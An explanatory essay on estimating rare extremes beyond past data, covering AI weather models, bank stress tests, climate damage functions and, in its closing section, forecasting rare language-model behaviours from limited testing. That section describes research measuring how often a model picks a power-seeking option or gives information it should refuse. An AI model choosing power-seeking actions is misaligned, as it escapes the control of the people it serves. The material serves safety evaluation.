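Scientists choose the starting points for restarted runs, so to calculate a return period they must also estimate how often the climate reaches such a point. If it does so once in 100 years, and one restart in 200 then exceeds the 2021 heat, this route alone produces such heat once in 20,000 years. Other weather patterns may produce it too, so the true frequency could be higher. A search for the most damaging change provides an example of what could happen, but not the fraction of runs needed for this calculation.

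### Storms stronger than an AI model's training data

Most AI weather models learn how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours from past weather data, without using physics equations. The data usually come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. AI models run at least 10,000 times faster than physics-based models. This speed would make it practical to study unprecedented storms with long simulations, if the models can produce storms stronger than those in their training data.

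Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this with the AI model FourCastNet. From its training data for 1979 to 2015, they deleted every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which removed nearly all cyclones of categories 3 to 5. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data but kept the strong cyclones. They then tested both versions, and a third trained on all the data, on 20 category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa.

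The control and the full version predicted the storms' growth fairly well but made them somewhat too weak. In the version without strong cyclones, growth slowed sharply near the 988 hPa limit, and pressure barely fell below 980. If a forecast began with a storm already beyond the limit, this version weakened it. Emergency planners would have received a forecast of a moderate storm with no sign that anything was wrong. All three versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones, so the usual tests would not have exposed the problem.

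Deleting the strong cyclones of only one ocean from the training data harmed the forecasts much less. When trained without those from the western Pacific, or without those from the North Atlantic, FourCastNet still forecast that every test storm in that ocean would intensify, many to well below 970 hPa. It could therefore apply what it had learned from strong cyclones elsewhere. It could not apply what it had learned from equally deep storms outside the tropics, which had stayed in the training data. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat of condensing water vapour.

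A real case from Dubai shows similar behaviour. In April 2024, the area around the city averaged 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, according to ERA5. The previous maximum in the training data was 33 mm. The AI models GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) attribute this to similar storms from other regions in the training data. When they trained GraphCast further on data that capped the rain in those storms at 30 mm, its forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm. This is weaker evidence than the cyclone experiment, which only withheld storms from the model, because capping the rain falsely teaches the model that such storms never bring more than 30 mm.

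A model can also underpredict an extreme event when its training data includes a similar one from elsewhere. GraphCast forecast only 30 to 60 mm of precipitation for five storms that each brought at least 90 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm.

### Forecasts of record-breaking weather in 2026

Forecasting a local record is a milder test, since the training data may include worse weather from elsewhere. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading AI models on about 249,000 heat, cold and wind records from 2020, counting each map cell and time separately. The main physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) was more accurate at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew with the margin by which a record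 was broken, and the paper concluded that the models could not extrapolate properly.

Later work found that much of the gap came from comparing different types of forecast. Each AI model was trained to minimise squared error, which pulls its single forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. If 38 °C and 42 °C are equally likely, the best such forecast is 40 °C. A record of 41 °C then has a 50% chance of being broken, but the forecast stays below it. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated all the forecasts in the same way before comparing them, and found that two of the three AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

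Newer AI systems produce a range of forecasts, as ECMWF's ensemble does. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares them on heat records in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the ECMWF ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. The share was 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast. The gap was smaller against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, where the AI systems missed 50% to 52% of records entirely and the ECMWF ensemble missed 62% to 63%.

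The choice of reference data affects such results considerably. ERA5 contains about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational data about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. The two AI systems lost much of their advantage when evaluated against ERA5.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, examined how far AI ensembles' advantage extends past a record. In two-day forecasts, four AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the ECMWF ensemble at the old heat record, and 55% to 62% better at two local standard deviations above it. Only 28 observations were that extreme. Most of the improvement came from assigning lower probabilities to extreme heat that did not occur, but on the 28 cases WeatherNext 2 did worse than the ECMWF ensemble. Results for wind were mixed.

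AI systems now predict the positions of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models do, and their intensity forecasts are improving. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored from 2025, but still made peak winds too weak, as ERA5 itself does. A newer system, WeatherNext Cyclones, was also trained on a dedicated cyclone database. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that it predicts intensity better than specialised physics-based models. Better data on strong storms may therefore have fixed a weakness that looked like a limit of the method.

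These results contradict the claim that AI forecasts generally fail beyond local records, but are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment, in which no comparable storm remained anywhere in the training data. Forecasting is also easier than estimating a risk, because a forecast starts from the real atmosphere a few days before the event, when much of the unusual weather is already in place. A risk model has to generate that weather, and at the right frequency.

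### When a simulated event is evidence about the world

If each step of a simulated disaster follows rules tested in similarly extreme conditions, the simulation is good evidence that the disaster is possible. A simulation of a storm like Hugo striking a crowded stretch of coast meets that standard. A few forecasts from the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down, so those storms were artifacts of the model.

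An event's absence from a simulation is weak evidence that it cannot happen. The same version of FourCastNet produced no realistic category 5 cyclones, although they occur every year. Early searches of climate and forecast models also tended to find no early-summer heat as extreme as the Pacific Northwest's in 2021. McKinnon and Simpson found such heat when they looked at more simulated years and more places.

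More runs of one model can't correct a biased estimate of how often an extreme occurs, because all the runs share the model's errors. If a model produces heat domes half as often as the atmosphere does, a million simulated years will give a very precise estimate of half the true frequency. Further real events can expose the error. McKinnon says in UCLA's *Are extreme heat waves happening more than expected?* that if 10,000-year heatwaves keep happening, the climate model may be missing something.

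Modellers can run a version of that test before the next disaster by withholding the worst known events from the model, as Sun and colleagues did, and checking whether it still produces them at a realistic rate. If it doesn't, there is no reason to trust its estimates for anything worse.

Simulated markets are harder to trust than simulated weather, because no physical law determines what traders do. The modeller has to choose rules for how traders behave, whether the traders are people or AI systems, and real traders may stop following them in a crisis.

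## Stress tests: choosing a scenario instead of a probability

In a stress test, a supervisor picks one crisis and calculates what it would cost. The calculation doesn't require a probability, and a supervisor can do it even though nobody knows how traders will behave in the next crisis or how often such a crisis will come.

*Stress-testing macro stress testing* (Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2012) divides every stress test into four parts: the holdings at risk, the scenario, a model that converts the scenario into losses, and a measure of the outcome. For a bank, the usual measure is capital, the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. Someone must then decide how to respond to the result, and a correct calculation doesn't guarantee a good decision.

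### One bank, two recessions

A hypothetical bank has $100 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital. Its supervisor wants it to have at least $4.5 billion left after two bad years. In the scenario, unemployment reaches 10%, house prices fall by 30%, and interest rates drop by one percentage point as the central bank tries to revive the economy.

The analyst next estimates the effect on each holding. Based on earlier recessions, the bank would lose 4% of its mortgages and 8% of its business loans. Its government bonds would gain 5%, because bond prices rise when rates fall. To the bank's capital, the analyst adds its ordinary profit over the two years, then subtracts the losses. The last column shows the results for a recession in which inflation pushes rates up by three percentage points.

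| $ billion | Holdings | Recession, rates fall 1 point | Recession, rates rise 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 50 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Business loans | 30 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Government bonds | 20 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Ordinary profit | | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Capital (8.0 at the start) | | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The bank passes the first test comfortably but falls $2.5 billion short in the second. The supervisor would then order it to raise that much from investors or stop paying dividends.

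### Historical, hypothetical and reverse tests

A historical test applies a real episode, such as the crash of 1987 or the crisis of 2008, to a bank's current holdings. A hypothetical test uses an invented scenario, which makes sense if the bank holds products that did not exist in 2008.

A reverse stress test starts from failure and looks for scenarios that would cause it. The recession in the example leaves the bank with $5 billion of capital if interest rates don't change. Each percentage point rise in rates costs the bank another $1 billion, so a rise of only half a point takes it down to its minimum capital, and a rise of five points leaves it with none. A manager who had seen only the first test would probably not have guessed that such a small rise would be enough. But a reverse test still depends on the loss model, and it won't find a bank run if the model leaves out depositors withdrawing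 their money.

Most supervisory tests assess each firm separately and fix market prices in advance, regardless of what the firms do. This repeats premise 4, the assumption that reactions to a risk don't change it. In a system-wide test, supervisors ask many firms how they would react to the same shock, then work out how those reactions would affect prices and the other firms.

### Who decides what is plausible?

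Supervisors look for "severe yet plausible" scenarios, meaning ones severe enough to matter and plausible enough for people to take seriously. Borio and colleagues observe that people often judge plausibility by historical experience. This makes the stress test depend on the short historical record it was supposed to get around.

*Macro stress tests and crises* (Alfaro and Drehmann, 2009) compared simple stress tests with what happened in a large sample of past banking crises. The vast majority of scenarios drawn from historical data were too mild, unless the economy was already weak before the crisis. The tests also tended to get the order of events wrong. In the tests, a deep recession causes the bank losses, but in the 43 crises Borio and colleagues plot, output generally contracted sharply only after the crisis had begun.

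A stress scenario as severe as the coming crisis would have seemed implausible in 2006. Banks were then paying 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points more than a nearly riskless rate to borrow from each other, and during the crisis that gap rose above 3 points. Borio and colleagues ask who would have taken seriously a test that included such a number.

They also rebuilt a typical pre-crisis stress test for securities backed by pools of loans. They treated each security like a company bond with the same rating and applied the highest default rates on record, essentially those of the Great Depression. They also cut the price of the bonds that did not default by three times the worst annual loss since 1990. Actual prices fell further than the test projected for every rating except AAA.

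Stulz describes how firms decide which scenarios to test when there are no data to settle the question, as with subprime securities before the crisis. A risk manager who wanted to spend money on testing a sharp fall in house prices had to argue with property experts who thought one unlikely, and the outcome depended more on the firm's culture than on its models. Stulz advises testing any credible threat of a financial crisis, even if its probability seems extremely small, but someone still has to decide which threats are credible.

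The next table sets three official scenarios beside what followed.

| Test | Scenario | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2002–08 | House prices rise for ten quarters, then fall 11% from their peak | Prices fell 18%, without the initial rise |
| European banks, 2010 | Greek bonds lose about 23%, and only those held for trading | Private holders lost more than half the face value in 2012 |
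| Large US banks, 2022 | Ten-year Treasury yield falls to about 0.75% | Yield rose to about 4% |

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee a large share of American mortgages. From 2002 their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), required them to hold enough capital to survive ten years of stress. Both reported more capital than the rule required in all 24 quarters it was in force, and prominent economists called their risk of insolvency "effectively zero" if they met the standard. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5 billion into them.

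Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of OFHEO's stress test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the business. The scenario was based on the worst regional losses OFHEO could find, which were on loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. House prices in the test followed prices in those states, rising by 2% over the first ten quarters before they fell. The scenario was therefore mild in the first few years of a mortgage, when default is most likely.

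OFHEO estimated its loss model once, on loans made between 1979 and 1997, and never updated the estimates. Frame and colleagues used that model to predict default rates from the actual path of house prices and interest rates. At the end of 2007, it predicted that about 0.5% of the loans would default within two years, but about 2% did. They then re-estimated the model every quarter on recent loans. In a third version, they added credit scores, loan paperwork, local unemployment and county house prices. The table shows when each version would first have required more capital than the fixed legal minimum for guarantees, which was 0.45% of the loans.

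| Loss model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | Almost a year earlier |
| Re-estimated, with extra variables | Second quarter of 2007 | Third quarter of 2006 |

The better loss model brings the warning forward by five quarters, compared with three for the harsher scenario. The original loss model was therefore a bigger problem than the mild scenario, although retellings focus mostly on the scenario.

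Both companies would have passed even the best version of the test until the middle of 2006, because it covered only loans they already held. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 not to include future loans, arguing that any assumption about them would be speculative. That is true, but leaving them out amounts to assuming there will be none.

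An earlier warning might also have come too late for the companies to raise capital without doing harm. Frame and colleagues point out that forcing them to raise a lot of it quickly would have made mortgages harder to get just as the housing market turned.

### European banks that passed

In July 2010 European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. Seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. Four months later the Irish government asked the European Union and the International Monetary Fund for a rescue, largely because of its banks.

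The Irish central bank then hired the investment firm BlackRock to estimate losses from the banks' own loan files. In March 2011 the central bank told the same two banks to raise more than €18 billion, about five times the shortfall that the European test had found in all 91 banks. The figures are not directly comparable, because the later test was stricter and the economy had got worse. Still, a gap that large points to the loss estimates as a cause. The European test had relied on what banks reported about their property loans, which BlackRock checked.

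In the next European test, in July 2011, the Franco-Belgian lender Dexia had core capital of 10.4% of risk-weighted assets under stress, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. Less than three months later, Belgium, France and Luxembourg had to rescue it.

Risk weights help explain the score. They reduce how much each asset counts according to how safe regulators consider it, and European government bonds could count as zero. A bank with €100 billion of assets, an average risk weight of 30% and €3 billion of capital reports a capital ratio of 10%, but a 3% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out that capital. Acharya, Engle and Pierret, in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests*, found that the losses projected by American and European stress tests compared well with estimates from market data. But they concluded that the tests required too little capital because the requirement depended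 on risk weights.

Dexia also funded long-term bonds with short-term loans, and its lenders stopped renewing them. The test measured whether a bank had enough capital, not whether it could replace its funding. The scenario itself was at fault on government debt. In 2010 it applied losses only to bonds that banks held for trading, but banks planned to keep most of their government bonds until they matured. The scenario left out a government default because governments could not publish a test in which one of them defaulted.

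### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day and asked for about $100 billion more. It had put much of its money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low. By the end of 2022, $91 billion of those bonds were worth about $15 billion less than the bank's accounts showed, and its equity was about $16 billion.

The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 combined a deep recession with falling long-term rates, as in the first column of the bank example. Each percentage-point change in rates moved the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds by roughly 6% in the opposite direction. Under the scenario, the bank would therefore have gained up to about $4 billion on the bonds whose losses later led to its failure.

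The bank never took that test, because a 2019 rule had loosened requirements for banks of its size and its first supervisory stress test was not due until 2024. The scenario was a poor test of interest rate risk in general, but a better one would not have been enough in this case. Accounting rules let the bank ignore losses on bonds it intended to hold until they matured, so its reported capital looked healthy. The usual model covers losses on loans and bonds, so it would also have missed the run by depositors.

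The bank had some warnings. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, it fell short in its internal liquidity tests in 2022, and in some cases managers switched to less conservative assumptions. When its interest-rate model showed a breach of a limit, they changed the model. No choice of scenario can prevent managers from responding to warnings this way.

### The American test of 2009

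The best evidence for stress tests comes from the spring of 2009, when investors could not tell which large US banks were solvent. The Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest and published each bank's results. Ten needed more capital, about $75 billion in all, and most of them raised it from private investors. Frame and colleagues report that people widely saw the tests as credible and thought they had reduced uncertainty about the banks.

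Frame and colleagues consider it critical to this success that the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that fell short and couldn't raise the money privately. That promise let regulators publish bad results without starting a panic, so investors had reason to believe the good ones. The scenario doesn't explain the success, because even its adverse case was hardly extreme. It assumed unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, below the actual average of 9.3%.

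The information in the results also mattered. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino found that stock investors had largely worked out in advance which banks would fall short, but learned from the results how large the shortfalls were. It is probably impossible to separate the effect of the test from the effect of the money behind it, because the two came at the same time.

### Warning of a crisis or managing one?

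Borio and colleagues conclude that stress tests of whole banking systems are poor at warning of a crisis but can be quite effective once it has started. They knew of no such test before 2008 that had identified the build-up of vulnerabilities. On 19 August 2008 the International Monetary Fund wrote of Iceland that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". The country's three large banks all collapsed in early October.

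Their argument is partly technical and partly about timing. Most models assume that losses grow in proportion to the shock and leave out forced selling and frozen lending, so only an enormous shock produces much damage in them, while fragile systems break down after ordinary shocks. Timing matters because measured risk is low just before a crisis (the volatility paradox). Every bank looks very healthy in a test held then, and anyone who doubts the result has to say so when confidence is highest. Once a crisis has begun, the sources of the losses are visible, and supervisors can more easily make banks act.

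The case of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac partly supports this view. Better data would have given a useful one or two years of warning, but both companies still scored well on the improved test during most of the boom.

Europe's experience suggests that stress tests help in a crisis only under certain conditions. The tests of 2010 and 2011, held during a crisis, gave no lasting reassurance. Borio and colleagues say a crisis test has to be properly designed. The European tests left out the scenario that investors feared most, and there was no common European fund to support the banks that failed.

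### The Federal Reserve opens its test

American banks now take a successor to the 2009 test every year, and the results help set how much capital each must hold. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment climbs to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since a 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). The results did not change any bank's requirement because the Federal Reserve (2026) had already frozen requirements until 2027 so that it could first take public comments on its models into account.

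For years the Federal Reserve (the Fed) kept much of its modelling private. Banks sued in December 2024, complaining that opaque models made their requirements volatile and sometimes unjustified (Hintze, 2026). In October 2025 the Fed proposed to disclose more, and it adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026, both times by a 6–1 vote. Under the new rules, the public can comment on scenarios and models every year, and the Fed will average each bank's results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*).

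鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, adds that averaging starts in 2028 and that the Fed expects its changes to cut the yearly volatility of requirements by about half. Simple arithmetic gives the same figure, because each new result replaces the one from two years earlier and counts for half. If the results are independent, the typical change is therefore half as large. Averaging also makes requirements respond more slowly. If a bank's projected loss doubles from 2% to 4% of its assets, its requirement will be based on 3% for the first year.

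A supporter of the October proposals argued in a statement published by the Federal Reserve (2025) that transparency would give people confidence in the test's fairness, and that outsiders' comments would improve the models. The second argument would have a good precedent if OFHEO's critics had been able to get an outdated model replaced.

By contrast, the law required OFHEO to publish every equation in its stress test in enough detail for anyone to repeat the calculation. Frame and colleagues argue that this made any change to the model slow and politically difficult, and that the test became a compliance exercise. Because the model was public, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could take on risks that it measured badly.

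Suppose the managers of the bank in the earlier example know that the test always pairs recession with falling rates, and they move $10 billion from business loans into government bonds. If ordinary profit stays the same, the bank's capital after a recession with falling rates improves from $6.0 billion to $7.3 billion, but its capital after a recession with rising rates, which the test leaves out, drops from $2.0 billion to $1.3 billion. If many banks make the same move, they will all hold the same bonds.

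The Fed has tried to limit how far banks can tailor their holdings to the stress test. It proposed moving the date for recording each bank's holdings from 31 December to 30 September, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025). A bank can't rearrange its holdings to suit a scenario published after that date. Large trading banks will also face two different market shocks each year, and the larger loss will count. Neither measure stops a bank from learning over several years which assets the models project small losses for.

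The other dispute is over the models themselves. In his dissent, also published by the Federal Reserve (2025), Governor Michael Barr calculated that the new models would have raised banks' projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed maintains that the reforms will have no material effect on overall requirements. Barr also complained that the new mortgage model ignores regional differences in losses. Of the variables Frame and colleagues added to OFHEO's model, county house prices and local unemployment improved its forecasts the most.

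Barr would rather make the tests non-binding and raise minimum capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*. Supervisors could then try severe scenarios without having to defend each one as the basis for a capital requirement. That would deal with the fitting problem better than secrecy does, but it would remove the direct link between a bank's particular risks and its capital.

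### The Bank of England's system-wide exercises

In its first system-wide exploratory scenario, which ended in 2024, the Bank of England gave about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms the same market shock and asked what they would do. It combined the answers, told the firms how the market would have moved as a result, and asked again. Some investment firms were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make. A test of a single firm could not have found this mismatch, because each firm's plan looked sensible on its own.

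A second Bank of England exercise covers private markets, where funds lend to companies and buy them outright without going through a stock exchange. These markets have grown enormously since 2008 and have little public price history for a statistical model to use. The exercise examines how a global supply and geopolitical shock that causes a deep recession would affect the flow of credit to companies, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In October 2026 the exercise was in the last stages of its first round, and it is due to end in 2027. AI is one of the subjects under discussion for the next exercise.

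The method uses what firms say they would do instead of modelling their behaviour. Firms know their own positions far better than a modeller does, but in a panic they may not do what they said they would.

### Climate tests and damage functions

Climate stress tests apply the same steps over a horizon of decades. The analyst starts from a path for greenhouse-gas emissions and uses climate models to project temperatures. A damage function then converts warming into lost economic output, and bank models convert the lost output into defaults.

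The simplest damage functions are formulas chosen to fit a few estimates of the damage from mild warming. In one based on Nordhaus's work, the share of output lost at T degrees of warming is 1 − 1/[1 + (T/20.46)²]. Weitzman, whose dismal theorem depends on extreme outcomes, suggested adding a second term, (T/6.081)^6.754, inside the square brackets. This term has little effect until the planet is much hotter than anyone has experienced.

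| Warming | Output lost, Nordhaus's form | Output lost, with Weitzman's term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 50% |

The world has warmed by about 1.5 °C, so past data can't show which column is right. Weitzman chose the second term so that half of output is lost at 6 °C, which he considered a reasonable guess.

More recently, economists have estimated damage from past weather. They compare a region's growth in unusually hot years with its growth in cooler ones, which removes permanent differences between countries such as Norway and Nigeria. These estimates are hard to apply to a permanently hotter climate. Suppose a year 1 °C above normal lowers output by 1%, and the climate then warms by 1 °C for good. If each year's damage disappears when the year ends, output stays 1% below what it would have been without warming. If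 warming instead takes a percentage point off annual growth for ten years before the economy adjusts, output ends up about 10% lower. If the economy never adjusts, the loss reaches 26% after 30 years. Decades of temporary hot spells contain little evidence on how people adapt to a permanent change, so this method also extrapolates, and premise 2 fails by design.

### The retracted damage estimate

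In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published estimates of this kind in *Nature*. They used about 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions and let the effects of a change in climate build up over several years. They calculated that by 2049 world income would be 19% lower than without further climate change, with a likely range of 11% to 29%, almost regardless of future emissions.

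The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors, publishes the climate scenarios that many of its members use in their stress tests. In November 2024 it adopted the new damage function for its fifth set of scenarios. Under current policies, projected losses from physical damage by 2050 rose to about 15% of world output, several times the network's previous estimate. The Potsdam institute also belonged to the group of research centres that produced the scenarios.

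In August 2025 *Nature* published a critique by Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who found that much of the result depended on one country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data for the late 1990s contained errors. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions dropped from 62% to 23%. According to a separate critique, neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks, so data from 1,600 regions contain much less independent information than the original error margins implied.

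Kotz, Levermann and Wenz corrected the data, changed how the model handled Uzbekistan's trends, and allowed for links between neighbours. Their central estimate changed little, to 17%, but the likely range widened to 6–31%. They agreed that the changes were too substantial for a correction, and *Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025, more than a year after the network adopted its results.

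The retraction shows that one faulty data series reached the scenarios central banks use with little checking. Dropping one country at a time is a routine way to test whether a result depends on any single country. The retraction doesn't show that climate damage will be small, and the new upper end is higher than the old one.

Bank models may underestimate the risk even when these numbers are right. Spread over 26 years, a 19% loss lowers annual growth by about 0.8 percentage points. A loss model fitted to past recessions will project few extra defaults from such a small slowdown. The bank would look safe because the damage is gradual in the scenario, while real damage would probably come partly as floods, crop failures and sudden falls in property prices.

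The calculation leaves out some of the largest possible losses, which would come from climate tipping points. A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which part of the climate system undergoes a change that is hard to reverse, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or of the Atlantic currents that warm northern Europe. None of the 1,600 regions has been through one in the past 40 years, so data on their growth can't be used to estimate the losses. A supervisor who wants a stress test to include the failure of the Atlantic currents has to add it to the scenario by hand, then get a separate estimate of its effect on assets such as mortgages in Bergen.

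## Predicting rare behaviour of an AI model from limited testing

Nobody can rerun the climate to see how often the Atlantic currents fail, but developers can test a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, on as many requests as their budget allows before releasing it. Even so, according to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, developers may test a model on thousands of requests, while the public may send it billions a day.

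After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3 million failures in a billion requests. After a million tests without a failure, the bound is still about 3,000.

The rule treats every passed test alike, although the model may have nearly failed some. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close the model came to failing each test and extrapolates from the closest cases.

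### From near misses to a forecast

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. A request's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that an answer to it shows some unwanted behaviour. Developers can estimate p by collecting hundreds of answers to the request and finding the share that show the behaviour. If the behaviour is producing a specific word or sentence, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word.

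One experiment tested for power-seeking. A question describes a government agency that wants help with its decisions, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or create new policies, which counts as power-seeking. The question stays the same while the system prompt changes. The system prompt is the set of instructions a business uses to set up the model, for example as a legal assistant. Here p is the probability that the model picks the power-seeking answer under a given system prompt.

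The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so extending it can't produce a probability above 1.
2. Take the ten highest scores and note what share S of the test set scored at least as high. Among 1,000 prompts, the highest score has a share of about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest about 1 in 100.
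3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through those ten points.
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score that one prompt in n should exceed, ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose the tenth-highest of 1,000 prompts has a p of 1%, the highest has 5%, and the others lie on a line between them.

| One prompt in | Score | Probability of the power-seeking answer |
|---|---|---|
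| 100 (tested) | −1.53 | 1% |
| 1,000 (tested) | −1.10 | 5% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −0.67 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.24 | 28% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.19 | 44% |

No tested prompt came close to making the power-seeking answer more likely than the alternative. The extrapolated line reaches 50% at about one prompt in 2.5 million, so a developer should expect about four prompts in ten million to make the power-seeking answer the more likely one.

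The same line gives the chance of at least one unwanted answer when the model answers each of n requests once. That chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance of an unwanted answer to request i. For a million requests with a p of one in a million each, it is 63%.

### Why a straight line?

When the shape parameter ξ is zero, the generalized Pareto formula for excesses over a high threshold becomes e^(−y/β). Its logarithm, −y/β, is a straight line in y. The corresponding distribution of maxima is the Gumbel, so Jones and colleagues call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method.

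Extreme value theory doesn't require ξ to be zero for these scores, and any other value would bend the line. Jones and colleagues justify zero by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the prediction error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. That error is minus the logarithm of a probability, and searching more requests for the worst one is a little like training for longer. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but it doesn't prove that ξ is zero. Fixing ξ also avoids estimating it from ten points, which would give a standard error of about 0.3.

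Some indirect evidence supports a ξ near zero. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) fitted tails to toxicity scores for four models' answers to 30,000 prompts. On the original scale from 0 to 1, the estimates of ξ were between 0.9 and 1.2, which implies an extremely heavy tail that a score with an upper limit can't have. After a transformation that removes the limits, the estimates for the most extreme 1% were between −0.18 and 0. These scores measure answers rather than elicitation probabilities, so the result mainly shows that the choice of scale matters. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, two versions of one model seemed to differ in ξ by 0.28, and the fits passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

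### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main test used requests for 19 kinds of information that a model should refuse to give. Another AI model wrote 100,000 requests for each. Jones and colleagues took test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, forecast the highest p among another 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecast with the measured value. The rival method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p.

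| Forecast of the worst request | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Forecast too low | 34% of the time | 72% of the time |

The Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The typical error was a factor of 47, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms.

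Anthropic's headline figure is higher, with 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten, but it covers only forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The 72% figure also covers much smaller test sets. In forecasts for 10,000 requests, increasing the number of tests from 100 to 1,000 cut the typical error from a factor of about 140 to about 19.

For power-seeking and two related behaviours, the forecast of the highest p was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The errors were larger, at 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, when no test prompt had made the unwanted answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does on real tasks.

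The larger set in these tests was at most 900 times the size of the test set. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion requests requires extrapolating by a factor of a million. On a logarithmic plot, that is at least twice the distance Jones and colleagues checked, although they describe billions of requests as needing "only slightly more extrapolation". The error from a wrong tail shape grows with distance.

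### A less favourable test

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on messages, marked as toxic, that people had sent to chatbots. The unwanted behaviour was starting the reply with an offensive word. With test sets of 44 messages, the typical forecast was too low for all eleven models at the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst.

For other scores, such as reply length, the forecasts were mostly too high, probably because those scores have an upper limit that the line doesn't account for. In a separate analysis of one model, forecasts for the offensive-word score were too low on average with 1,000 test messages and too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the method by adding a fixed safety margin.

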